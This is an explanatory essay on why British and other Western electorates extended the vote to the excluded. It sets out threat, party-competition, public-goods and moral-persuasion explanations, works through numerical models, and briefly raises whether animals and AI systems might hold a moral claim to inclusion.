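# Why voters extended the vote to others, and what this implies for animals and AI systems

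## Who held the vote, who decided, and why sharing it is puzzling

The franchise, or suffrage, is the legal right to vote and the rules that determine who has it. In 1800 those rules shut out almost everyone, even in countries with old parliaments. Over the next 130 years most Western countries changed them until nearly all men, and in many places nearly all women, could vote. Some did so after a revolution, as France did in 1848 when it adopted universal male suffrage. But often, without a revolution, people who already had the vote, or the parliament they had elected, passed a law giving it to others who had no legal way to force them to. The incumbent electorate is the people who hold the vote when an extension is being decided, and the excluded are the people whose admission is in question.

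Much of the argument about why voters extended the vote to others concerns Britain, which went from a narrow electorate to universal suffrage without a revolution, through Acts of Parliament passed in 1832, 1867, 1884, 1918 and 1928.

### Why it looks like a bad bargain

Doubling an electorate halves the weight of each existing vote, which alone would be a reason for voters to refuse. The larger worry is money. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson ask why, if democracy tends to bring higher taxes and redistribution, the people who will pay for them would agree to it. By their figures, British taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927, though some of that rise came from the First World War.

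The median-voter idea is the usual way to make this worry precise. Suppose a group must choose a single number, such as a tax rate, by majority rule. Each voter has a favourite rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it. The median voter is the one whose favourite is in the middle, and that favourite beats any other rate. Against a higher rate, the median voter and everyone with a lower favourite form a majority, and against a lower rate, the median voter and everyone with a higher favourite do. Politicians who want to win therefore move towards the median voter's favourite, so policy changes when the median voter's position changes.

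Suppose five people have yearly incomes of 10, 10, 20, 60 and 100, an average of 40. The only policy is a flat tax whose proceeds are shared equally among all five. A person with income y gains the tax rate times (40 − y), so anyone below the average gains and anyone above it loses. If only the three richest can vote, the median voter earns 60 and wants no tax, so there is none. If all five can vote, the median voter earns 20 and wants the highest workable rate. Suppose this is 50 per cent, because at higher rates people would move their work out of the tax collector's reach (Acemoglu and Robinson's model has a ceiling of this kind). The tax then raises 100, each person gets 20 back, and the five incomes become 25, 25, 30, 50 and 70.

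If the three original voters must decide whether to admit the other two, the richest stands to lose 30 and the next richest 10, while the third stands to gain 10. They refuse by two votes to one. British parliaments faced versions of this question for a century and repeatedly ended up extending the vote.

How much richer people lose by agreeing depends on how unequal the group is. With incomes of 30, 30, 35, 45 and 60, the average is still 40, but the same 50 per cent tax costs the richest person only 10, and the next richest 2.5. Basu, Boix and colleagues (2022), in *Democratizing from Within*, used votes in the House of Commons between 1830 and 1918 to estimate what share of men each British member of Parliament (MP) wanted to enfranchise. MPs from highly unequal constituencies preferred a share 10 to 20 percentage points lower than MPs from highly equal ones, whatever their party. This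 correlation cannot show what MPs were thinking, but it is what one would expect if they took into account the kind of loss in the five-person example.

The example assumes that people vote in their own financial interest, and that the new voters are poor enough and numerous enough to make the median voter poorer. The second condition did not hold in 1832, when the new voters were largely middle-class men. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, working-class voters became the majority in urban constituencies only with the Act of 1867. The later reforms are therefore more puzzling than the first and most famous one.

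### The five Acts

The percentages of men in this table are Basu and colleagues' estimates. "Boroughs" are towns that had their own MPs, and "counties" are the mostly rural areas around them.

| Act | Main change | Who had the vote afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1832 | Qualifications varied from place to place | 11.8% of adult men |
| 1832 | Added occupiers of property worth £10 a year in boroughs and £50 renters in counties | 17.4% of adult men |
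| 1867 | Added borough householders who paid local taxes, and lodgers paying £10 a year | 33% of adult men |
| 1884 | Carried the borough rules over to the counties | About 55% of adult men |
| 1918 | Added virtually all other men over 21, and women over 30 who met a property qualification | Nearly all men and 8.5 million women |
| 1928 | Put women on the same terms as men | Nearly all adults |

Nobody knows exactly how many people could vote before 1832, because voter registration began with that year's Act. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck 2015) gives two historians' estimates. One is 344,000, which counts only people who actually voted in 1831, and the other is 410,000 to 450,000, which allows for abstainers. For the electorate after the Act, Aidt and Franck give a range of 620,000 to 800,000, and Acemoglu and Robinson use 813,000. Aidt and Franck also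 express the change as a rise from 2–3 per cent to 4–6 per cent of the English population. These percentages are far smaller than those in the table, mostly because they are shares of the whole population rather than of adult men. Women and people under 21 made up about three quarters of the population, so multiplying a share of the population by roughly four gives the share of adult men.

*How many people could vote in the UK after the 1832 Reform Act?* (Spychal 2026), the newest work on the period after 1832, models the share of men who could vote in every constituency. At the 1847 election, at most 16.6 per cent of the United Kingdom's adult men were on the register. The true share was probably nearer 15 per cent, since a man with property in several constituencies could vote in each of them and so appears more than once. The maximum was 20.8 per cent in England and 7.5 per cent in Ireland,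 and across constituencies it ranged from one man in fifty in County Mayo to more than half the men of Beverley in Yorkshire. The same £10 threshold admitted about 9 per cent of men in Stoke and 25 per cent in the London borough of Lambeth, where rents were higher.

Acemoglu and Robinson have the electorate growing from 1.4 million to 2.52 million in 1867. UK Parliament has it growing from one million to two million, but only counts England and Wales, so the sources disagree less than they seem to. Carlisle, in *On the Second Reform Act, 1867*, says about one man in three had the vote after the reform, as the table does, but gives reasons to doubt that all of these men could actually vote. Registration involved deadlines, forms, often incompetent officials, and courts where a rival could object to a man's claim. Some estimates suggest that as many as half of the qualified working-class men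 never managed to vote. Henry Broadhurst, a stonemason, was elected to the House of Commons before he was able to vote in a parliamentary election.

The estimates differ little after 1884. According to LSE's *History of General Elections*, about 40 per cent of men still had no vote at the 1885 election, so about 60 per cent had one. Basu and colleagues put the share with a vote at 55 per cent.

Sources agree more closely on the size of the 1918 electorate than on the share of women who could vote. The electorate rose to 21.4 million, from 7.7 million according to UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Act 1918* or 7.9 million according to Peplow (2018), in *The Representation of the People Act, 1918*. Parliament's own pages describe the 8.5 million new women voters in one place as about two-thirds of the country's women and in another as 40 per cent. The lower figure probably includes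 girls, because the 1928 Act, which let women vote from 21, brought the number of eligible women to 15 million, and 8.5 million can hardly have been as little as 40 per cent of adult women ten years before. Legislators expected the 1918 Act to admit about 6 million women, according to *Electoral Register Timescales*, but the first register had 8,479,156. They set the age limit at 30 because with a limit of 21 women would have outnumbered men, as they did from 1928, when they became 52.7 per cent of potential voters.

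### Who decided

Strictly speaking, Parliament extended the vote in Britain, not the voters. Parliament consisted of the elected House of Commons, the unelected House of Lords and the monarch, whose assent a bill needed to become law. Basu and colleagues complain, with some justification, that theories of democratization are framed in terms of "the rich" and "the poor" and neglect the legislators who had the formal power to change the rules.

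Before 1832 the link between voters and legislators was also weak. In many constituencies a patron, typically a large landowner, effectively chose the MPs, who ran unopposed. Elsewhere voters had more independence, but voting was public until 1872, so a landlord could see how a tenant had voted. Aidt and Franck therefore treat election results in this period as evidence about "voters and patrons" together.

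Voters had a real say in only one step of the 1832 Act's passage, and the other decisions lay with MPs, hereditary peers and the king. Osborne (2017), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, gives the sequence of votes. The first bill passed the Commons in March 1831 by 302 votes to 301. The government then lost a vote on a detail, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, asked the king for an election. Aidt and Franck call that election "effectively a referendum" on reform, and the reformers won it. The new Commons passed a second bill by 136 votes, but the Lords rejected it by 41. A third bill became law in June 1832, but only after the king had agreed to create enough new lords to outvote its opponents if necessary.

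Voters had no such moment in 1867. Britain held no general election between 1865 and 1868, and during that time a Liberal reform bill failed and a Conservative government passed its own. Carlisle suggests that some MPs, perhaps enough to decide the outcome, voted for the Conservative bill without understanding what it would do. Both points make it harder to read the Act as the considered wish of the existing electorate.

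Other countries divided the power differently. In 1848 the rulers of nearly all the German states widened popular participation in government under pressure from revolution. *Bringing Politics Back In* explains that the United States Constitution left each state to define its own electorate. Occasionally existing voters decided directly, as when men in some American states, and later in Switzerland, voted in referendums on whether women should vote.

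It matters who decided, because evidence about one group of deciders can mislead us about another. Aidt and Franck find that voters and patrons close to the rural riots of 1830–31 swung towards reform. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019) studies how MPs voted in March 1831, when reform passed by one vote, and finds that unrest in towns had some influence on them, while unrest in the countryside had none. Both results could be right, because they concern different people deciding on the same reform within a few months of each other.

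### Four explanations

Each of the four main explanations can be read as a change to the five-person example. The threat explanation, which Acemoglu and Robinson defend, is that those in power extended the vote to prevent revolution or serious unrest, in which they might have lost far more than a tax would take. The party-competition explanation is that the choice was made by politicians who wanted office, and a party or faction extended the vote because it expected the new voters to support it. The public-goods explanation, from Lizzeri and Persico in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, is that a wider electorate pushed politicians away from private favours and towards services that benefit everyone, which many existing voters wanted, so existing voters did not have to lose. The moral-persuasion explanation is that those in power did give something up, and did so because enough of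 them came to think exclusion wrong.

The explanations differ in what they require of the excluded. The first requires them to pose a threat. Party competition and public goods require that, once admitted, they can vote back, meaning they can reward or punish politicians at the next election. Moral persuasion requires only that they have a claim others can recognise. William Gladstone, then a Liberal minister, made such a claim in 1864 when he told the Commons that any man who was neither unfit nor dangerous was "morally entitled to come within the pale of the Constitution."

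British working men had all of these on their side at one time or another, which is largely why historians still argue over which of them won those men the vote. Animals and AI systems belong in the discussion because they may have only the moral claim. An animal cannot state that claim itself, so it depends on an ally, an existing voter who will campaign for it.

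## Fear of revolution: the vote as a binding promise

People in power who feared a revolution could have offered the excluded money instead of the vote. Parliament, for example, could have paid more poor relief or cut taxes on food. So fear can explain why the rich would give something up, but not why they would give up control over every later decision about taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the poor would not have trusted an offer of money to last. Earlier scholars had linked democracy to social conflict, but as far as Acemoglu and Robinson knew, nobody had described the vote as a way of making a promise binding. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), written when they shared that prize, calls their approach the standard framework for studying how political and economic development affect each other.

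### Why the poor would not trust a payment

A promise has a commitment problem when its maker will later have a reason to break it and the recipient knows this. Suppose a slump brings large crowds onto the streets, and a frightened parliament promises the poor a yearly payment. The crowds go home, and a year later trade has recovered, the organisers have jobs, and nobody could raise a crowd that large. Parliament still controls taxation and no longer has a reason to pay. The poor can foresee this during the slump, while they are still strong, so they value the promise at little more than one year's payment. If a revolution would give them more than that, they have reason to revolt.

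The vote solves the problem because it changes who makes the later decisions. Once the poor are a majority of voters, they set the tax themselves, whether or not there is a threat of revolution, and no longer need to rely on anyone's promises.

The poor also cannot credibly promise the rich compensation or low taxes in return for a peaceful reform. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out, nobody has a reason to go on compensating a former elite after it has given up power. The rich therefore keep control until the alternative is worse than losing it.

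### The model

Everyone in the model is either rich or poor, and the poor are the majority. Each person owns some capital, meaning land, machinery and skills, and the rich own more of it. A unit of capital earns A in the market, or a smaller amount, B, if its owner uses it at home, where the government cannot tax it. The only policy is a flat tax, and the government divides the revenue equally among everyone, as in the five-person example. The highest workable tax rate is (A − B)/A, because above it people do better by moving their capital home.

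Time runs in periods, which it is easiest to think of as years. In each year in which the rich still hold power, events happen in this order:

1. Everyone learns whether a revolution is possible this year. The chance that it is possible is q, and it does not depend on what happened the year before.
2. The rich decide whether to give all the poor the vote. If they do not, they set the tax themselves.
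3. The poor decide whether to revolt. If there is no revolt and they have just received the vote, they set the tax.
4. People put their capital to work, and receive their incomes.

A revolution always succeeds in a year when it is possible. The poor take the share μ of the capital that survives, and the rich have nothing from then on. In other years a revolution would destroy everything, so nobody attempts one.

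People also value later income less than current income. The discount factor, β, is the weight they put on next year's income compared with this year's. With a β of 0.9, an income of 1 every year for ever is worth 10 today.

### A worked example

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Poor people's share of the population | λ | 0.8 |
| Capital of each poor person | hᵖ | 1 |
| Capital of each rich person | hʳ | 16 |
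| Average capital | H | 4 |
| Income from a unit of capital in the market | A | 1 |
| Income from a unit of capital at home | B | 0.6 |
| Share of capital that survives a revolution | μ | 0.4 |
| Discount factor | β | 0.9 |

If the rich concede nothing, a poor person's income is 1 a year. After a revolution, 40 per cent of the average capital of 4 survives, which is 1.6 per head of the old population. Only the poor share it, and they are 80 per cent of that population, so each gets 1.6/0.8 = 2.0 a year.

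In a democracy the poor choose the highest workable tax, 40 per cent. A poor person keeps 0.6 of their own income and receives 40 per cent of the average income, or 1.6, which makes 2.2 in total. A rich person's income falls from 16 to 11.2. So the poor slightly prefer democracy to revolution, and the rich strongly prefer it, because revolution leaves them with nothing.

The rich would rather pay only when they have to. The most they can offer in a dangerous year is the same 40 per cent tax, which gives each poor person 2.2 for that year. In a quiet year they pay nothing, and the poor person is back to 1. Compared with democracy, this arrangement costs the poor 1.2 in every later quiet year. Those years come with a chance of 1 − q, and β reduces their weight, so the arrangement is worth as much as a steady yearly income of

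2.2 − 0.9 × (1 − q) × 1.2 = 2.2 − 1.08(1 − q).

Acemoglu and Robinson have the same expression in general form in their equation 3. There the value to the poor of the largest possible temporary transfers is

[Bhᵖ + (A − B)H − β(1 − q)(A − B)(H − hᵖ)] / (1 − β).

With the numbers above, this is [2.2 − 1.08(1 − q)]/0.1, where dividing by 0.1 just converts a yearly income into its value today. A revolution is worth 2.0/0.1, so temporary transfers can prevent one only if 1.08(1 − q) is less than 0.2, which requires q to be above about 0.81.

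If revolution is possible in one year out of five, temporary transfers are worth 1.34 a year to a poor person, less than the 2.0 from a revolution. The rich would gladly pay, but the poor would not accept payment alone. If revolution is possible in nine years out of ten, the same transfers are worth 2.09, and the poor accept them. The rich do not need to offer the full amount, since a tax of about 37 per cent in years when revolution is possible would be enough.

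### A frequent threat makes extension less likely

The model implies that the excluded are less likely to win the vote when they are better organised and can threaten revolt more often. People who can threaten revolt nearly every year can make the rich keep paying nearly every year, so they can trust an offer of money. The rich extend the vote to people who can threaten revolt now but expect to lose that power soon, because those people cannot trust that the payments will continue.

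This depends partly on the assumption that neither side acts on what happened in earlier years. In reality, the poor might remember whether the rich paid in quiet years, and threaten to revolt at the next opportunity if they stop. Acemoglu and Robinson consider this in an appendix and find that the threat helps transfers prevent revolution, but only up to a point. Rich people who stop paying can still save themselves at the next crisis by extending the vote then, so the worst punishment they face is democracy. If crises are rare, they will take that risk. With the numbers in the example, transfers can prevent a revolution when q is above about 0.44, compared with 0.81 in the simpler version. Below 0.44, the rich still have to extend the vote.

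The published result also had an error, and Acemoglu and Robinson issued a correction in 2018. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) identifies the erroneous result as Proposition 1, which states that the rich extend the vote whenever q is below the threshold. The example shows how this can fail. Suppose q is 0.5 and everyone expects the rich to extend the vote in any crisis. A poor person who accepts a transfer this year and waits will then get the vote fairly soon. Accepting and waiting is worth 2.1 a year, more than the 2.0 from revolution, so the poor would not revolt and the rich could safely put off reform. But the rich cannot put it off in every crisis, because the poor would then have no reason to expect the vote.

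In the remaining outcome, the rich extend the vote in some crises and gamble on a transfer in others, with a small chance that the gamble ends in revolution. With these numbers, the rich are certain to extend the vote at the first crisis only if q is below about 0.31. Above that, the chance that they extend it in any given crisis falls gradually, reaching zero at 0.81. The surprising conclusion therefore still holds despite the error, but as a tendency rather than a sharp cutoff.

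### Germany's welfare state

Acemoglu and Robinson use this conclusion to explain why Germany had a welfare state before it had a democracy. In the late nineteenth century the German Social Democratic Party was by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, while Britain and France had no strong socialist parties. Yet Germany did not become a democracy until 1919, after military defeat had brought it close to revolution. In the 1880s its chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, introduced social insurance instead. In the model's terms, Germany had a high q. Its workers could expect the benefits to continue, because they would still be organised the next year and the government would still have reason to fear them.

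German men already had the vote, which weakens this comparison, because Bismarck cannot have been offering workers insurance in place of it. Unified Germany put no economic limits on who could vote from its first election in 1871, when only about a third of British men had the vote (Toscani 2013, *Why High Human Capital Makes Good Revolutionaries*).

Acemoglu and Robinson reply that German voters had little power. Parliament could not appoint ministers, and landlords controlled how people voted in the countryside. Prussia, the largest state, also divided voters in its own elections into three classes by how much tax they paid and gave each class the same number of electors. According to Toscani, one very rich man could in principle have chosen a third of the electors by himself.

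This reply is fair, but it changes what the theory is about. The vote binds the rich only if elected officials control taxes and spending, so the number of voters can be a poor measure of how much the rich have conceded. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) notes that Bismarck also banned the socialist party while he was outbidding it. The model does not give the rich the option of repression.

Russia offers a closer test. In 1864 the tsar's government set up elected district assemblies that could tax and spend, and gave peasants a larger share of the seats in some districts than in others. Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2017), in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, found that peasants received fewer seats where they had rebelled more often in the years before. Most theories of democratization predict the reverse, so this is good evidence for the model. Later spending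 on schools fits the model less well. If organised peasants without representation can force the government to keep paying, unrest should have increased school spending more in districts without an assembly than in districts with one, but it increased it less. Peasants with a record of unrest may have received fewer seats for some other reason, which the study does not identify.

### What Earl Grey meant by "revolution"

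The model predicts that reform will come when people in power are frightened and stall when they are not. Acemoglu and Robinson find this pattern in Britain. In the 1850s Lord John Russell, a Liberal leader, tried several times to extend the vote to better-off workers, but the Commons saw no need for reform and was largely hostile. The Reform Act of 1867 came after a sharp economic downturn and the Hyde Park riots of 1866. In Sweden, too, full democracy came after the protests of November 1918, which conservatives saw as a revolutionary threat.

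They begin, however, with a quotation from Earl Grey, the prime minister who brought in the first Reform Act. According to Hansard's *HL Deb 22 November 1830 vol 1 cc604-18*, a published record of parliamentary debates, he told the Lords, "The principle of my reform is, to prevent the necessity for revolution." Osborne argues that by "revolution" Grey meant a complete change of the electoral system, including universal suffrage, and not an uprising. If so, the quotation supports the threat explanation less than it seems to. Osborne also shows that Acemoglu and Robinson give the wrong year for the speech and join the quotation to a remark that he could find only in a newspaper printed a year later.

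The debate mostly supports Osborne's reading. The Earl of Radnor, a more radical peer, had just told Grey that the country would reject a timid reform. Grey answered that anyone who would reject a moderate one wanted revolution, not reform. Earlier in the speech, he had discussed the riots then spreading through the farming districts. He promised to relieve the labourers' distress and to suppress their "outrages" with "severity and vigour", but did not suggest giving them the vote. Grey certainly wanted to satisfy the public before it demanded more, which is a kind of fear. But the sentence is weak evidence that he expected an armed revolt, and the rioting labourers gained almost nothing from the Act.

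### Extending the vote to only some of the excluded

That last point is a problem for the model as well as for the quotation. In the model, the rich give the vote to everyone or to no one. Acemoglu and Robinson explain that giving the vote to only some of the poor would achieve nothing unless the poor became the majority of voters, because otherwise the rich would still set the tax. Yet most British men still had no vote after the Acts of 1832 and 1867. Taken literally, the model implies that neither Act should have reassured the poor, although working men did form the majority of voters in urban constituencies after 1867.

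People at the time noticed this. Osborne reprints an article from November 1831 in the *Poor Man's Guardian*, a radical newspaper, which compares the government to a rich man who owes twenty men a sovereign each. He pays the five strongest and most influential in full and asks them to keep the other fifteen away. The five represent the middle class. On this account, the Act of 1832 was more a way to split a dangerous alliance than a promise to the poor. It gave the vote to those members without whom the others could do little.

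In *Democratization or Repression?* (1999), Acemoglu and Robinson add a middle class to the model. If only the rich and the middle class can vote, the median voter is middle-class and wants a moderate tax. The poor may gain enough from this tax not to revolt. But if they don't know how strong the government is, they may see a partial concession as a sign of weakness and be encouraged to revolt. Because of this risk, the rich may have to choose between repression and giving everyone the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this argument to explain why Argentina's elite went straight to full democratization in 1912.

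With this addition, the theory can explain both Britain's gradual reforms and Argentina's single large one, depending on what people without the vote believed about their rulers. But historians can rarely observe such beliefs, so the addition also makes the theory harder to disprove.

### Can the poor organise a revolt?

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in the book that developed the theory, admit to using Occam's razor "rather brutally and heroically". One simplification in their 2000 paper is to treat all the poor as a single player, which leaves out the difficulty of starting a revolution. They justify this by arguing that nobody can gain by staying at home while others fight, because the winners can exclude that person when they divide the property. They mention but set aside another difficulty, that each poor person may stay at home because they expect everyone else to.

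The model sets aside a large problem, which is that a person deciding whether to join a revolt will think about their own chances of gaining land or being shot, as well as what the poor as a group would gain. It also assumes that the poor are organised enough to overthrow the government this year, but so badly organised that they may not be able to do it again for a long time.

Ellis and Fender (2011), summarised in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), offer one way to fill the gap. In their version, each poor person has some private information about how strong the regime is, and they decide publicly, one after another, whether to rebel. A revolution needs all of them, so at first anyone who thinks the regime is strong can stop it by refusing. But each person who joins gives the rest evidence that the regime is weak, and eventually people may join regardless of their own information.

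Revolutions of this kind start suddenly, which makes it more plausible that a threat could appear and then vanish, as the theory requires. But the theory also requires the rich to know exactly when they are in danger and what would be enough to calm things down, and that is harder to believe when revolutions are sudden. Rulers often get this wrong. *Democracy by Mistake* (2020) examines every democratization since 1800 and finds that deliberate choice by those in power, for any reason, can explain at most about a third of them. In most of the others, rulers who were trying to prevent democracy made mistakes that weakened their hold on power.

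### Can the rich take the vote back?

The argument depends on the vote being harder to withdraw than money, and the model assumes that it can't be withdrawn at all. France is hard to reconcile with that assumption. It adopted universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but new restrictions in 1850 took the vote away from 2.8 million men. Louis Napoleon's coup followed in 1851.

In the worked example, extending the franchise no longer prevents revolution if the poor face more than about a 2 per cent chance each year of losing the vote for good and returning to an income of 1. Above that level, a poor person does better from revolution than from the vote. The threshold is this low partly because democracy gives the poor only a little more than revolution does, 2.2 against 2.0.

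Acemoglu and Robinson accept that coups happen, but argue that excluding people becomes harder once they have the vote and have formed political parties. This is plausible, and it may explain why the French restrictions came only two years after universal male suffrage was introduced. British governments never reversed any of the five Acts. But if Acemoglu and Robinson are right, the vote becomes a binding promise only in the years after the rich grant it, as voters organise. The poor have to give up their chance of revolution before they know whether that will happen.

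### Inequality and repression

The model also implies that more unequal societies will find it harder to avoid extending the vote. The table below shows the worked example with only the capital of each rich person changed.

| Capital of each rich person | Poor person's income after a revolution | Poor person's income in a democracy | Temporary transfers are enough if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | There is no threat to buy off |
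| 11 | 1.5 | 1.8 | q is above 0.58 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 2.2 | q is above 0.81 |
| 21 | 2.5 | 2.6 | q is above 0.93 |
| 26 | 3.0 | 3.0 | Revolution is possible every year |

In the most equal case, a revolution would give the poor no more than they already have, so the rich never need to concede anything. As the rich get richer, the poor have more to seize, and temporary payments prevent a revolution only if the threat is nearly constant. If each rich person had more than 26, even extending the vote would not prevent a revolution, because the poor would gain more from it than from any tax they could impose.

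The political scientist Carles Boix's 2003 theory also starts from the demands of the poor for redistribution, but it reaches the opposite conclusion. As Toscani summarises it, inequality makes democratization less likely because the rich have more to lose from it and repression becomes cheap by comparison. In the worked example, democracy costs a rich person 3.2 a year when they have 11 units of capital, 4.8 when they have 16 and 6.4 when they have 21. If repression always worked and cost each of them 5 a year, the rich would extend the vote in the first two cases and repress in the third. *Democratization or Repression?* comes to a similar conclusion, so the disagreement is mainly about whether the rich have an army they can rely on. Basu and colleagues found that British MPs from more unequal constituencies wanted a smaller electorate, which fits Boix's theory better than it fits the 2000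 model.

Boix also stresses how easily the rich can move their wealth. Landowners cannot take their estates abroad, so they have good reason to fear a poor majority that can tax them. Owners of more mobile assets can threaten to leave, which keeps taxes down, so they fear democracy less and are more willing to offer the vote. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, however, a lower ceiling on taxes also makes the vote worth less to the poor, who are then less willing to settle for it. If B rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the highest workable tax falls to 30 per cent and democracy gives a poor person only 1.9 a year, less than the 2.0 from a revolution.

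### Fear of the state

Ansell and Samuels (2014), in *Inequality and Democratization*, doubt that the poor were the main actors. In their account, the pressure for reform comes from newly wealthy groups, such as manufacturers, merchants and professionals, who lack political power. These groups want the vote because they fear that a state they do not control will tax them or seize their property, not because they want to tax the rich. Income inequality can therefore favour democracy, because it may be a sign that such groups are growing, while land inequality favours the old elite.

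This fits the Act of 1832 better than a story about the poor does. In the debate where Grey spoke, the Marquess of Lansdowne, a member of his new cabinet, argued that reform was needed because the country's great commercial and manufacturing interests had no direct connection with the legislature. He added that he could support only a reform that left property and knowledge with a share of the representation, preferably the larger share.

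Fear of the state explains much less about the later Reform Acts. A manufacturer who fears the state has a reason to want a vote for himself, but no obvious reason to share it with his workers, who might use it to tax him. Acemoglu and Robinson find little evidence that middle-class people in Britain wanted working men to have the vote, apart from a few radical MPs from the large industrial cities. Yet in 1867 a Parliament that middle-class voters had helped to elect gave the vote to hundreds of thousands of working men.

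## Party competition: new voters as supporters

People in power often quarrelled with one another, and a faction that is losing an argument among existing voters can bring in new voters who agree with it. The threat explanation leaves this out because it treats the rich as a single group. Party competition can explain why one party wanted a reform that the other opposed, and why the parties disagreed about whom to admit.

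### Landowners against industrialists

Llavador and Oxoby (2004), in *Partisan Competition, Growth and the Franchise*, base the idea on a conflict over economic policy. Industrialists want the state to help industry by paying for railways, schools and other things that make factories more productive, or by giving up revenue through tariff cuts. Landowners would bear part of the cost and, in the model, gain nothing, so they want no such help. Factory workers want more of it than the typical industrialist does, because it raises their wages and they have no other income to tax. Farm workers want less than factory workers do, and perhaps none.

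Suppose 55 landowners and 45 industrialists have the vote. As long as everyone votes for their own side, the landowners always win. Then a quarrel over religion keeps 11 landowners at home for one election, and the industrialists take office by 45 votes to 44. If the industrialists only cut tariffs, the landowners will restore them after winning the next election. So the industrialists also give the vote to 20 factory workers who share their view on trade. All 55 landowners vote in the next election, but they lose by 65 to 55.

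This works only if the elite is divided, since landowners and industrialists who agreed about trade would have no reason to recruit anyone. The industrialists must also expect to lose office without the workers' votes, and the workers must vote as the industrialists expect. As in the threat model, the vote turns a temporary advantage into a lasting one, but here the advantage belongs to a party rather than a crowd.

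The theory also predicts when the industrialists will stop extending the vote. Suppose the question is how much to spend on industry, rather than just whether to have free trade. With 20 workers admitted, the median voter is one of the richest industrialists, who wants to spend little because he pays the most tax. Each further worker moves the median towards industrialists who want to spend more. With 55 workers admitted, the median voter is the middle industrialist. Admitting more workers would push spending above what he wants, so his party then opposes further reform. Llavador and Oxoby give the example of J. C. Christensen, a Liberal prime minister of Denmark, who froze electoral reform when he suspected that his party would not benefit.

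### Conservatives who wanted everyone to vote

A landowners' party faces a different choice. In the model, voters must have a minimum income, and factory workers earn more than farm workers. Lowering the minimum a little therefore admits the factory workers first, and they oppose the landowners. If landowners are a majority of the elite, they will keep the vote to the elite, but if they are a minority, they may do better by giving it to everyone. Suppose there are 45 landowners, 55 industrialists, 80 factory workers and 150 farm workers who vote with their landlords. The landowners lose by 135 to 45 if only the factory workers gain the vote, but win by 195 to 135 if the farm workers gain it too.

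This would explain why German men had the vote so early. Bismarck introduced universal male suffrage in northern Germany in 1867 and kept it for the unified empire. Liberals were strongest among the wealthy in the cities, and he expected peasants, who were mostly loyal to the king, to outvote them. The workers' movement was still small. But the plan depended on how the new voters behaved, and when socialists began to do well at elections, Bismarck turned to banning their party.

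Llavador and Oxoby examine eleven countries and conclude that economic growth and democratisation went together when the elite was split over economic policy, landowners were politically weak and industrial workers were already numerous. Switzerland is probably their best case. In 1848 its Liberals, who had just won a civil war against the Conservatives, extended the vote without any threat of revolution, though less widely than the Conservatives wanted. They then created a single currency, abolished internal tolls and opened the way for private railways. In Spain and Italy, where the elite was not split over economic policy, the vote stayed narrow and industry lagged. In Chile after 1874 and Germany after 1867, where there were too few industrial workers, conservatives extended the vote widely and, according to Llavador and Oxoby, did little for industry.

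Germany is an odd fit for that last group, because its industry grew very fast after unification. The test is also weak because Llavador and Oxoby sorted the eleven histories themselves, knowing what their theory predicted.

Britain also fits the model badly. The Act of 1867 was a partial extension passed by a Conservative government, which should never happen under the model. It admitted town workers and left out most farm labourers, the reverse of what a landowners' party should want. Liberals also generally favoured a wider vote than Conservatives. Basu and colleagues estimate that between the 1840s and the 1910s, the share of men whom Liberal MPs wanted to enfranchise was more than 50 percentage points larger, other things being equal. That gap is consistent with a simpler version of party competition, in which the party closer to the poor expects their votes and the other party does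 not.

### The middle class as recruiter

Acemoglu and Robinson describe a variant in which a class recruits the new voters. Suppose middle-class politicians hold power in four years out of ten, and the rich in the other six. Middle-class people own less than the average, so they gain from a tax whose revenue is shared out equally, but they can impose it only while they are in office. If they give working people the vote, they may hold power in only two years out of ten, but working-class politicians, who also want the tax, will hold power in five. The tax is then in force for seven years out of ten instead of four.

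Acemoglu and Robinson don't think the middle class pushed for wider suffrage to gain supporters, since middle-class people in Britain expected to pay the resulting taxes, not to receive the revenue. In France, the middle-class Republicans did not want universal male suffrage in 1848. Sweden comes closer, because its Liberals formed a coalition with the Social Democrats to force full democracy on the Conservatives, but those Liberals included many workers. Middle-class opposition in Britain had softened by 1867, according to Chase (2017), in *The Popular Movement for Parliamentary Reform in Provincial Britain during the 1860s*, but this doesn't show that the middle class led the campaign for reform.

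### How the 1867 Act passed

For some years before 1865, the leaders of both British parties kept voting reform off Parliament's agenda. The Liberal prime minister, Lord Palmerston, opposed reform, and the Conservative leader, Lord Derby, willingly helped him avoid it. Palmerston died in October 1865, and Earl Russell, formerly Lord John Russell, succeeded him. Gladstone, who led the Liberals in the Commons, introduced a moderate reform bill in 1866.

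A group of Liberals led by Robert Lowe thought even this bill too generous and joined the Conservatives against it. In June 1866 they passed an amendment to the voting qualification by 315 votes to 304 (EBSCO, *Reform Act of 1867*), and Russell's government resigned. Derby formed a minority government, with Benjamin Disraeli leading it in the Commons. On 23 July the Reform League, which campaigned for votes for all men, marched on Hyde Park. The police tried to keep the marchers out, but the crowd broke through the railings.

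Disraeli began with a narrower proposal than the Liberals', saw that it would fail, and replaced it with a wider one. The new bill offered the vote to borough householders who paid rates, a local tax, directly. Many working men did not qualify, because their landlords paid the rates and added them to the rent. In May 1867 a Liberal MP, Grosvenor Hodgkinson, proposed abolishing that arrangement, and Disraeli accepted the amendment in a nearly empty House. The bill passed its final Commons stage in July without a recorded vote. It was far more radical than the bill that had brought down the Liberals a year earlier.

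The same MPs had rejected a moderate reform and then passed a radical one, with no election in between. To find out why, *Taking the Leap* (Moser and Reeves, 2014) analysed 60 recorded votes on the two bills. An MP's party predicted his vote in all but three of them. It rarely mattered whether his constituency had too few MPs for its size or had grown quickly, so MPs from fast-growing industrial cities were no more likely to support reform than those whose seats a single patron controlled. Lowe and the philosopher John Stuart Mill, both Liberals, voted the same way in 32 of the 46 votes for which both were present, although Mill wanted votes for women as well as working men.

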